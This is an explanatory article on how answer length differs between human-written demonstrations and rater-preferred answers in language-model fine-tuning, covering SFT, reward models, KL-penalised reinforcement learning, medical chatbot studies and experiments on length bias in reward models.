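# Length and verbosity gaps between people who write demonstrations and people who rate answers

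## What do demonstrations and preference comparisons each teach a model about length?

After training a large language model to predict text, developers commonly use two kinds of human data to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. A *demonstration* is an answer someone writes as an example for the model. A *preference comparison* records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. The answers that judges prefer tend to be longer and more detailed than the answers that people write. This difference, the *length gap*, causes problems when developers fit one scoring model to both kinds of data, because the demonstrations point to shorter answers than the comparisons do.

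The pattern for collecting both demonstrations and comparisons comes largely from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A single pool of about 40 hired contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, so comparisons accumulate much faster than written answers. Because the same pool did both jobs, a length gap in such data need not come from differences between two groups of people; writing and judging are different tasks. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strong model sometimes supplies the demonstrations instead of people.

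### One prompt in both kinds of data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. His own 21-word summary mentions the date and the beach, says he is terrified, and asks what to bring and do. That summary is a demonstration, and the dataset stores it paired with the post.

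A model trained on raters' choices summarised the same post in 28 words. It added the cycling, replaced "terrified" with "a bit nervous and excited", and ended with thanks. Stiennon and colleagues report no votes on these two summaries, but suppose a rater picked the longer one. The data would record only the post, the preferred summary and the rejected one. The rater may have liked the cycling, the milder wording, the thanks or the extra length, but the record would be the same in each case.

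Votes are available for another post, in which a woman planning her wedding worries about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary took 26 words and wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other took 14 words and was accurate, but it missed most of the post. Four raters chose the longer summary and three the shorter. The researchers picked this case out of ten contested ones to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often raters prefer longer summaries. It does show how a comparison can mix length with other differences, in this case accuracy and coverage.

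These raters were not told to favour length. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight on those near the top, and "concise" came fifth. The rater guidance in the appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* warns against "overly long or rambling answers". Stiennon and colleagues also restricted the length of the written summaries, keeping only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on judged quality.

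### Supervised fine-tuning copies a length

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations token by token. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x; a model seen this way, as a probability distribution over answers, is called a *policy*. Training minimises the average of

−log π(y | x) = −Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

over the demonstrations. The last token in the sum is a marker that ends the answer, and this is where length comes in. At each of the first twenty words of the beach summary, training raises the probability of the word the man wrote and so lowers the probability of stopping there. After the twenty-first it raises the probability of stopping. If qⱼ is the chance of stopping after word j, an answer has exactly n words with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ₋₁)qₙ, and a demonstration pushes every factor towards its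 own n.

Zeng and colleagues show that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the writers' answers and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a perfectly fitted model would reproduce the writers' whole spread of lengths. If half the writers answer a question in 20 words and half in 200, the model should write 20 words half the time and 200 the other half, rather than always writing about 110.

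One small experiment suggests that training on short demonstrations does not guarantee short answers. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small model that tends to give very long answers, on short reference answers from two question-answering datasets. They expected shorter output, but the ratio of generated length to reference length rose by factors of 1.24 and 1.26. They suspect that the fine-tuning was too slight to change the model's existing tendencies, or that it disrupted the model's stopping mechanism.

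### A comparison ranks two lengths

Comparisons usually go into a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both leaves it unchanged. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

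Take the wedding vote, four to three. If a reward model had to fit that pair alone, the longer summary would lead by log(4/3), or about 0.29. Now suppose that the score is the sum of a content term and w points per word. The longer summary has 12 extra words, so

0.29 = (difference in content) + 12w.

The longer summary's lead comes entirely from content if w is 0 and entirely from length if w is 0.024. If w is 0.05, the longer summary is worse in content by 0.31 and wins on length. All three values fit the vote perfectly, so only other pairs, in which length and content don't rise together, can distinguish them.

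A comparison also doesn't show which length is best. Suppose a rater has an ideal length in mind and, given two answers equally good in content, picks the one closer to it. If the rater picks a 26-word answer over a 14-word one, the ideal must be above 20 words, but it could be 25 or 500. A demonstration gives a specific length, though that length may reflect the writer's patience more than anyone's ideal.

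### From scores to a trained policy

The developers next train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards what scores well. (The best-known such algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO.) Training on the score alone would carry the policy far from ordinary text, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

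maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, normally the SFT model, and β sets the price of departing from it. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two purposes. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

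Demonstrations set the lengths the policy starts from, and the penalty keeps it close to them, while comparisons pull it away. That pull can be strong. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their final policies. If the reference policy found the two wedding summaries equally likely, a lead of 0.29 in reward would make the longer one about 315 times as likely as the shorter at the exact optimum. Practical training only approximates that optimum, but it can still turn a four-to-three preference among raters into a stronger one in the model.

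### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations can yield a reward too. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes *inverse reinforcement learning* as a method that "infers a reward under which the demonstrated behavior is preferred". The procedure starts with a guess at the reward, trains a policy on it, and compares the policy's answers with the demonstrations. It then raises the reward of the demonstrations, lowers that of the policy's answers, and repeats until the two are hard to tell apart. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as choices, but a rater chooses between two options while a demonstrator chooses among all possible ones. On this reading, the man with the beach date turned down every longer summary he could have written, though he may have stopped typing without considering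 any of them.

The weight such a reward puts on length depends on the policy it is fitted against. The update favours longer answers when the policy writes less than the demonstrators, and shorter ones when it writes more. Wiliński and colleagues built a reward from eight measurable features, including length, and froze it after the first fit. The frozen reward put positive weight on length, and in further training the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 in the demonstrations. Refitting the reward as the policy changed kept answers near 648 tokens. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but not how long human writers' answers are. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparison term to this kind of objective, so that a single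 reward is fitted to both writers' demonstrations and raters' comparisons.

### Length, detail and verbosity

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the extra words do. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and gets one of these answers:

- "Seven minutes in boiling water for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one, then cool it."
- "Good question! For a soft yolk, boil it for seven minutes. So seven minutes is the answer."

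Both answers have 17 words, so they are the same *length*. The answer with two cooking times has more *detail*. The answer that opens with a compliment has more *verbosity*, meaning words that add length without useful content. "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" could replace that whole answer. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) likewise defines a verbose response as one that could express the same meaning in fewer tokens.

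The distinction is harder to keep when measuring verbosity. Zhang and colleagues used only questions with very short correct answers and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, count the characters by which a response exceeds a minimal sufficient answer. If "seven minutes" were that minimum, both egg answers would score badly, and about equally. The paper avoids this problem by using only prompts that a short reply clearly satisfies, such as requests for a capital city or a one-line command. For open questions, a judge has to weigh length against need. A rating scale in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) explicitly allows for this, so a long answer to a complex question and a short answer to a simple one can both earn the mark for the right amount of detail.

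Poddar and colleagues labeled the content of 500 responses from ten models to mostly factual questions. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text, and helpful additions and explanations together made up about a third. Irrelevant text made up 18% and pleasantries about 5%. Some of the models tended to run on, which inflates the irrelevant share, and newer models may differ. Still, much of the text beyond the minimal answer was detail that a reader might want.

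### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Researchers often use the same name for three different measures of length difference. The first, the length gap proper, compares demonstrations with preferred answers to similar prompts. The second compares the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. The third compares the model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations and preference comparisons can even push a model's answer length in different directions. Suppose a person writes a 40-word demonstration, and a rater compares two model answers of 90 and 120 words and picks the 90-word one. The chosen answer is 30 words shorter than the rejected one but 50 words longer than the demonstration. A reward model trained on many such choices would score shorter model answers higher, but the policy might still write much longer answers than the person did.

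In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets in which the chosen answer was the longer one only slightly more than half the time. Reinforcement learning still raised average output from 100 to 230 tokens on one task, from 203 to 257 on another and from 59 to 94 on the third. A slight preference for longer answers in the data can therefore accompany a large increase in the policy's output length, which also reflects reward model errors and the effects of optimisation. The starting lengths came from existing SFT models and may differ from what people would have written for those prompts. Only one dataset used human annotators' judgments; another used upvotes, and the third used automatically generated preferences.

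Preference comparisons give only partial evidence about the length gap between the answers people write and the answers raters prefer, and how much they give depends on what raters saw. By Stiennon and colleagues' counts, raters chose between a human-written summary and a model's in about 28,000 of roughly 65,000 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from pairs of model outputs, so raters in those pairs did not judge the length of human-written answers.

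## How much longer are preferred answers than the answers people write?

The length gap is easiest to measure where raters chose between a person's answer and another answer to the same prompt. Labelers preferred a model's summaries of Reddit posts about 70% of the time, although a length limit kept those summaries within 24 tokens of the human ones. Health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers 79% of the time, and the chatbot's were four times as long on average. In every comparison, the answers also differed in ways other than length. In other studies physicians did better with much shorter answers, and in some training datasets people wrote the longer ones.

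### Reddit summaries under a length limit

Stiennon and colleagues used an unrepresentative sample of the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. A first round of cleaning left 287,790 posts. The researchers cut these to 123,169 by keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and removing some that contained profanity or belonged to follow-up posts. Their reward model scored the discarded summaries more than half a point lower on average, and a summary that scores half a point lower than another has only about a 38% chance of being preferred, so the filtering removed many weak summaries. The token limits also limited the length gap, because a model that has to stay under 48 tokens can exceed a poster's summary by at most 24 tokens.

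In its account of the project, OpenAI reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the feedback-trained models "converged to the longest allowable length". Labelers preferred the summaries of the larger feedback-trained model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to the posters' summaries about 70% of the time. They preferred those of a still larger model, which had only supervised training on the demonstrations, 43% of the time.

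To estimate how much of the 70% came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicts the labeler's choice from the source of each summary (a particular model, or the posters) and from the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c · log(length of A / length of B)),

where s_A and s_B are overall scores for the two sources and c is the weight on length. If the two lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and only σ(s_A − s_B) remains. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model against the posters, this came to about 65%.

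The five-point drop is easier to interpret as log odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 70% preference is 0.85 in log odds and a 65% preference is 0.62, so length contributed about 0.23. If, for illustration, the model's summaries averaged 45 tokens and the posters' averaged 34, c would be about 0.8, and doubling a summary's length would raise its chance of being preferred from 50% to 64%.

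Length therefore explains about a quarter of the 20 points by which the model beat an even split with the posters. Stiennon and colleagues also estimated that length explains about a third of the feedback-trained model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

Both shares depend on how well the regression can separate a model's length from its other qualities. This requires summaries from the same source to vary in length, and those from a model that nearly always writes up to the limit vary little. For such a model, the estimate relies on the other models' summaries and on the assumption that extra length helps every source equally. Like a single comparison, the regression also can't separate padding from information. If a labeler chose the longer beach summary only because it mentioned the bicycle trip, part of the win would still count as an effect of length.

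Ratings of the summaries suggest that the extra words often added information. Labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A 4 for coverage meant the summary lacked at least one important piece of information, and a 7 meant it lacked none. The feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all four scales, most clearly on coverage, and models with better coverage tended to score better overall. Summaries from the feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters earned a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those from the supervised model of the same size.

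The labelers mildly preferred longer summaries when little else differed. Given two summaries from the same supervised model, they chose the longer one 57% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers edit existing summaries to improve them, then had other labelers choose between the two versions without knowing which was the edit. The second group preferred the edit 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% of the time when it was shorter. They preferred the edit 85.6% of the time overall, which implies that about three-quarters of the edits made the summary longer.

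### News highlights for readers who have seen the headline

The labelers also scored summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and one of the comparisons was between two kinds of human-written text. The standard reference summaries, which are the lists of highlights from the news site, averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54 out of 7. The articles' own first three sentences averaged 475 characters and scored 6.23. By a linear regression, the opening sentences would have scored 5.68 if they had averaged 314 characters, so length accounts for about four-fifths of the difference.

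Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that the highlights did so badly, so they reread a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of these, labelers had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. The highlights omitted a key point in 13 of those 20 cases, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. The researchers attribute this to editors often writing highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A text that is the right length for its original readers can therefore be too short for raters who see less context.

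According to OpenAI, the feedback-trained model's news summaries also beat the highlights once length is controlled. This result relies on extrapolating a regression far beyond most of the data. The model's summaries averaged 175 characters, with a standard deviation of 30, and scored 5.25. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.87 more points, so the predicted score for a 314-character summary is about 6.5. But the model wrote almost no summaries that long, as 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above its average.

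### Physicians' and chatbots' answers to patients

Without a length limit, the gap can be much larger. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on Reddit's medical forum AskDocs and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without being told the source, and they preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

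To check whether length explained this, the researchers looked only at the longer physician answers. The judges' preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% for physician answers longer than the median, and to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%) for the longest quarter.

The answers in this check still differed in length. A physician's answer needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had 168 words or more. Since physicians' answers averaged 52 words overall, the longest quarter must have averaged less than about 175. The longer physician answers also got higher marks for quality and empathy, perhaps because those physicians took more care. The fall from 78.6% to 62.0% therefore isn't due to length alone.

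Raters also judged the chatbot's answers to be good or very good in quality 78.5% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the physicians' answers. They judged the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic 45.1% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the physicians'.

Sometimes the answer rated higher for empathy was rated lower for quality. One person asked whether to see a doctor after running into a metal bar. The physician listed the warning signs and advised going to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list and added explanation, reassurance and advice to rest. All three judges preferred the chatbot's answer. On average, they rated it far higher than the physician's for empathy but slightly lower for quality (4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.67).

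Another person had had a cough for weeks. The physician wrote a short answer that suggested a decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma, while the chatbot's longer answer recommended fluids, a humidifier and hand-washing. Two of the three judges chose the physician's answer.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that length may have made the chatbot seem more empathetic, and that the judges were coauthors and did not rate accuracy separately. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers on a forum, not people writing for a training dataset.

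*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) replicated the result with a large online sample and found that the chatbot's answers had more biomedical and emotional information, more validation of the patient's concerns, more structure and more encouragement to follow up. Most of these take extra words. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that they believed came from a physician.

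Newer models show the same advantage over forum replies. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors compared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians. They rated the physicians' replies significantly more negatively in every domain except the use of references. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (2026), physicians from several regions ranked GPT-4's answers first on average, Meta AI's second and other physicians' last.

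In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients read answers to questions about weight-loss surgery and rated their length from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4, so the physicians wrote too little and the model slightly too much. If the scale is roughly linear, the ideal was about 60% of the way from the physicians' length to the model's. A vote for the longer answer would not have shown that the model's answers were too long. The patients also found the model's answers more complete (4.5, compared with 3.4) and more empathetic, so they may have wanted longer answers from physicians because content was missing.

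### When the shorter or human answer does better

Evaluators don't always prefer a chatbot's longer answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), physicians outperformed ChatGPT at advising on drug treatment, although their median answer was 77 words and the chatbot's was 186. But the evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in at least 98.6% of cases, which may have affected their judgments.

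*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026) includes a small blinded comparison of reports on complex medical problems. Physicians scored the human reports higher for reliability, clarity and new information, although the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant. Both kinds of report had the same median rating for appropriateness of length. Someone preparing a report on a difficult case may write more than a volunteer on Reddit does, which would leave little or no length gap for raters to notice.

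Instructions can also widen or close the gap. *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (2025) told the specialists to "be concise" and had them time each answer. If those answers were used as demonstrations, their length would partly reflect that instruction. In *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to use roughly as many words as the human provider had. A preference study designed this way would avoid most of the difficulty in the AskDocs comparison, though the model might still fit more content into the same number of words.

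Language models used as preference raters also favour longer medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers that the same judge ranked for the same question, adjusting for the model that wrote each answer and the order in which the answers appeared. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on one set of questions, and between 1.66 and 3.00 places higher on a set of multi-turn conversations, depending on the number of turns. These figures do not measure the judges' error, because longer answers may have contained more useful material.

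### How long are the demonstrations in training data?

The forum replies and news highlights had other purposes before researchers used them as references. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT, by contrast, wrote their answers specifically to train a model. Some of the prompts came from the contractors themselves and others from users of OpenAI's programming interface:

| Source of prompt | Demonstrations | Mean length (tokens) | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
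|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contractors | 12,845 | 38 | 9 | 18 | 41 |
| Users | 1,533 | 88 | 15 | 39 | 88 |

These demonstrations are very short, but many of the tasks needed only short answers. Some prompts gave a few worked examples and asked for one more. If the task was to label the sentiment of a tweet, for example, "Positive" was a complete answer. The researchers also made several training examples from one such instruction by varying the worked examples. On the users' prompts, demonstrations were more than twice as long on average.

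The prompts also differed between the two kinds of data. About 89% of the demonstrations were written for contractors' prompts, while 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model came from users. Even if raters didn't prefer longer answers, the ones they chose would probably be longer than the average demonstration, because users' prompts called for longer answers. Measuring the gap fairly requires the same prompts on both sides, or at least the same mix of tasks. OpenAI's length tables cover prompts and demonstrations but not the outputs that contractors ranked, so they provide only one side of the comparison.

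Demonstrations from a model can be shorter or longer than those from people. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, worked with three collections:

- Alpaca has 52,000 examples with answers from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.
- Evol-Instruct has 70,000 examples, with answers from ChatGPT to instructions of varying complexity.
- LIMA has 1,000 examples, of which its makers took 750 from community websites and wrote 250 by hand.

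LIMA's answers were on average more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest in Alpaca, and the 1,000 longest in Evol-Instruct were more than twice as long as LIMA's. Replacing LIMA's human answers with Alpaca's would therefore widen the gap between demonstrations and long preferred answers, while replacing them with the longest Evol-Instruct answers, which ChatGPT wrote, would shrink or even reverse it. However, LIMA's answers were chosen for quality, so their length isn't typical of what people write when a developer hires them to answer prompts.

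### Do long demonstrations produce preferred answers?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether length is an easy way to choose good demonstrations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on LIMA. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Alpaca-trained model won 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA-trained model won 28.3%; the rest were ties. The two models wrote answers of similar length, even though LIMA's demonstrations were more than twice as long as the Alpaca ones. Demonstration length evidently has only a loose effect on the length of answers to new prompts, perhaps because those prompts call for different kinds of answer.

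The researchers also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a model judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. All the models in this table started from Llama-2-7B:

| Demonstrations used for fine-tuning | Average answer (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 52,000 in Alpaca | 586 | 2.74% |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 2.74% |
| 1,000 longest in Alpaca | 1,810 | 3.16% |
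| Same 1,000, after GPT-3.5 improved their style and detail | 1,732 | 6.00% |

The LIMA-trained model wrote more than twice as much as the model trained on all of Alpaca but won no more often. GPT-3.5's revisions nearly doubled the win rate while the answers became slightly shorter. Raising the limit on output length made one of the best models write 38% more but hardly changed its win rate.

Zhao and colleagues then lengthened the rival models' answers to match those of the model trained on long examples. In one test they blocked the token that ends an answer until the model had written 150 tokens. In another, with a different base model, they asked for a certain number of paragraphs. Two model judges, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, still preferred the model trained on long examples, so they weren't choosing on length alone. But the test is somewhat unfair to the rivals, because a model that can't stop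 where it normally would may repeat itself, and a good judge should mark that down.

Zhao and colleagues also had people compare the model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers with the one trained on all 52,000. They told participants to ignore length and collected 425 preferences, of which 71.0% were for the model trained on long answers. They consider their tests, taken together, conclusive evidence that a bias towards length does not explain their results. The model judges' verdicts at matched lengths support this conclusion, but the human study is weaker evidence because participants still saw answers of different lengths and may not have been able to ignore the difference.

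GPT-3.5 scored Alpaca's examples one at a time for AlpacaGasus, a filtered version of the dataset that kept only those with at least 4.5 out of 5. Most of the 1,000 longest examples got 3.5, so the filter would have removed them. Yet GPT-4 and PaLM 2 later preferred the answers of a model trained on the 1,000 longest examples to those of a model trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. A developer who screens demonstrations one by one and then collects comparisons between finished answers can thus create a length gap even when models do all the writing and judging.

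## What does a reward model learn about length from comparisons alone?

In most preference datasets, the longer answer wins only a little more often than the shorter one. A reward model fitted to those choices can still score answers mainly by length, and a policy trained on its scores can write far longer answers than raters' choices justify. The fullest evidence dates from 2023 and comes from small models. Newer reward models seem to depend less on length, though some still favour padded answers that people reject.

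### A slight lean in the data, a strong one in the scores

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of their three preference datasets, starting from Llama-7B, a small open model. WebGPT has 19,600 examples with long answers to general questions, judged by humans. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of short replies with automatic labels. The rejected reply in each pair is the one a model wrote under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

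The researchers found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. To measure length bias in the reward scores, they generated eight answers to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and reward within each set. The average correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, where 1 would mean that reward rises in a straight line with length.

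A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even if raters choose the longer answer only slightly more often and the model doesn't exaggerate that tendency. Suppose raters choose for many reasons, including length, but the reward model can detect only length. Its best fit to the WebGPT labels is to score the longer answer log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, higher in every pair. It would correctly predict that raters pick the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but its scores would depend only on length.

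Something close to this seems to have happened on WebGPT, where the reward model agreed with the raters 61.5% of the time, only six points better than always picking the longer answer. On RLCD, the reward model was right 80% of the time, 17 points better than always picking the longer answer. It had therefore learned a good deal besides length, though its scores still followed length closely.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, saw a similar pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they scored 4,000 model outputs, longer ones tended to get higher rewards. But the pattern depends on what the raters are judging, and a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons for harmlessness, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3,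 and reinforcement learning did not lengthen the answers.

### How much of the gain in reward is length?

Reinforcement learning raised the average reward on all three datasets. To find out how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training by length into 20-token buckets. They calculated how much the average reward changed within each bucket, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the answers had stayed the same length.

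Suppose answers of 100 to 120 tokens score 0 and answers of 220 to 240 tokens score 0.8, both before and after training. A policy that moves from short answers to long ones gains 0.8 in reward, but reward within each length range doesn't change.

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, or about 2%, was a gain among answers of similar length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit before training and had less room to grow.

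The 2% figure is uncertain because training more than doubled the length of WebGPT answers, leaving few length buckets with many answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain that didn't come from length rose to 15%. This comparison is fairer, but the total gain in reward was only 0.20, so the 15% figure is still imprecise.

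Like the regression on Reddit summaries, this method attributes the benefit of useful content to length when that content takes more words. One WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before training, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and also discussed magnetic sorting, glass, cups, salt and sand. If that answer scored no better than other answers of its length, the analysis would attribute its whole improvement to length.

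### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

L is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They kept the KL penalty in the main version and removed it in another. As a further check, they did no reinforcement learning and simply took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, compared each system with the SFT model:

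| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on every dataset. The researchers warn that the judges may have favoured long answers, though a simple preference for length doesn't fit the WebGPT results. There, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons with answers of 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The longest answers also did worst on RLCD.

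Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this result. Repetitive rambling is improbable under the SFT model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. If they are right, a reward for length can produce useful detail, at least when answers start out short. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the learned reward models than against rewarding length, because after training on tens of thousands of comparisons, the models guided the policy no better than a token count did.

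### Attempts to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the reward, subtracted a penalty for length, and replaced overlong answers with others from the same batch. Whenever training succeeded, the answers were still longer than the SFT model's. The length penalty and the replacement of overlong answers each failed on two of the three datasets because the reward stopped rising.

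Some of the extra length could be removed with little effect on the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated judges still preferred the shorter answers to those from standard training 49% of the time. The win rate was lower on Stack (46%) and RLCD (41%).

The researchers then changed the comparisons used to fit the reward model. *Length balancing* deletes pairs until the longer and shorter answers win equally often at each size of length difference. *Random pairing* adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt, even if raters had rejected the first answer in its original pair. A third approach kept only about half the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had little confidence. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, then its correlation with length:

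| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

After balancing, the WebGPT reward model was barely more accurate than chance. Deleting pairs lowers accuracy somewhat in any case, but a drop this large suggests that the model had learned little from WebGPT apart from length. It could learn more from Stack. Balancing lowered accuracy there too, but the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy while writing 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model's 203. Lower accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not always mean a worse policy.

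Random pairing was the only change that weakened the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. It had less effect on answer length. Stack answers still averaged 256 tokens, and RLCD answers grew from 94 tokens under standard training to 112.

### A few easy pairs can set the direction

On RLCD, the correlation with length barely fell after balancing. To see why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through five passes of training. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the difference over the last four passes. A large positive average means that the reward model scored the preferred answer much higher, and a large negative one means that it scored the rejected answer much higher.

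The reward model gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores, and it learned little from those pairs. In the few pairs where it scored the preferred answer much higher, that answer was mostly the longer one. In the great majority of its confident mistakes, raters had chosen the shorter answer. The model had learned to confidently favor longer answers in both cases.

A likely reason is that length is a feature of every pair. Each comparison shifts the model's scores slightly, and the shifts due to length add up across thousands of pairs. A more specific feature, such as naming the right software function, may matter in only a few. The easy, high-confidence pairs can't be the whole explanation, because dropping them left the WebGPT correlation at 0.67.

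Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that a few consistent pairs can teach a reward model to prefer lists. They started with about 71,600 comparisons and deleted every example containing a list. A reward model trained on the rest preferred an answer with a list to the same answer without one 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding about 100 of these pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised the preference to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. The list was the only difference between the answers in each added pair. Answers in real data rarely differ only in length, but nearly every pair differs in length to some degree.

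### How training enlarges a small lead

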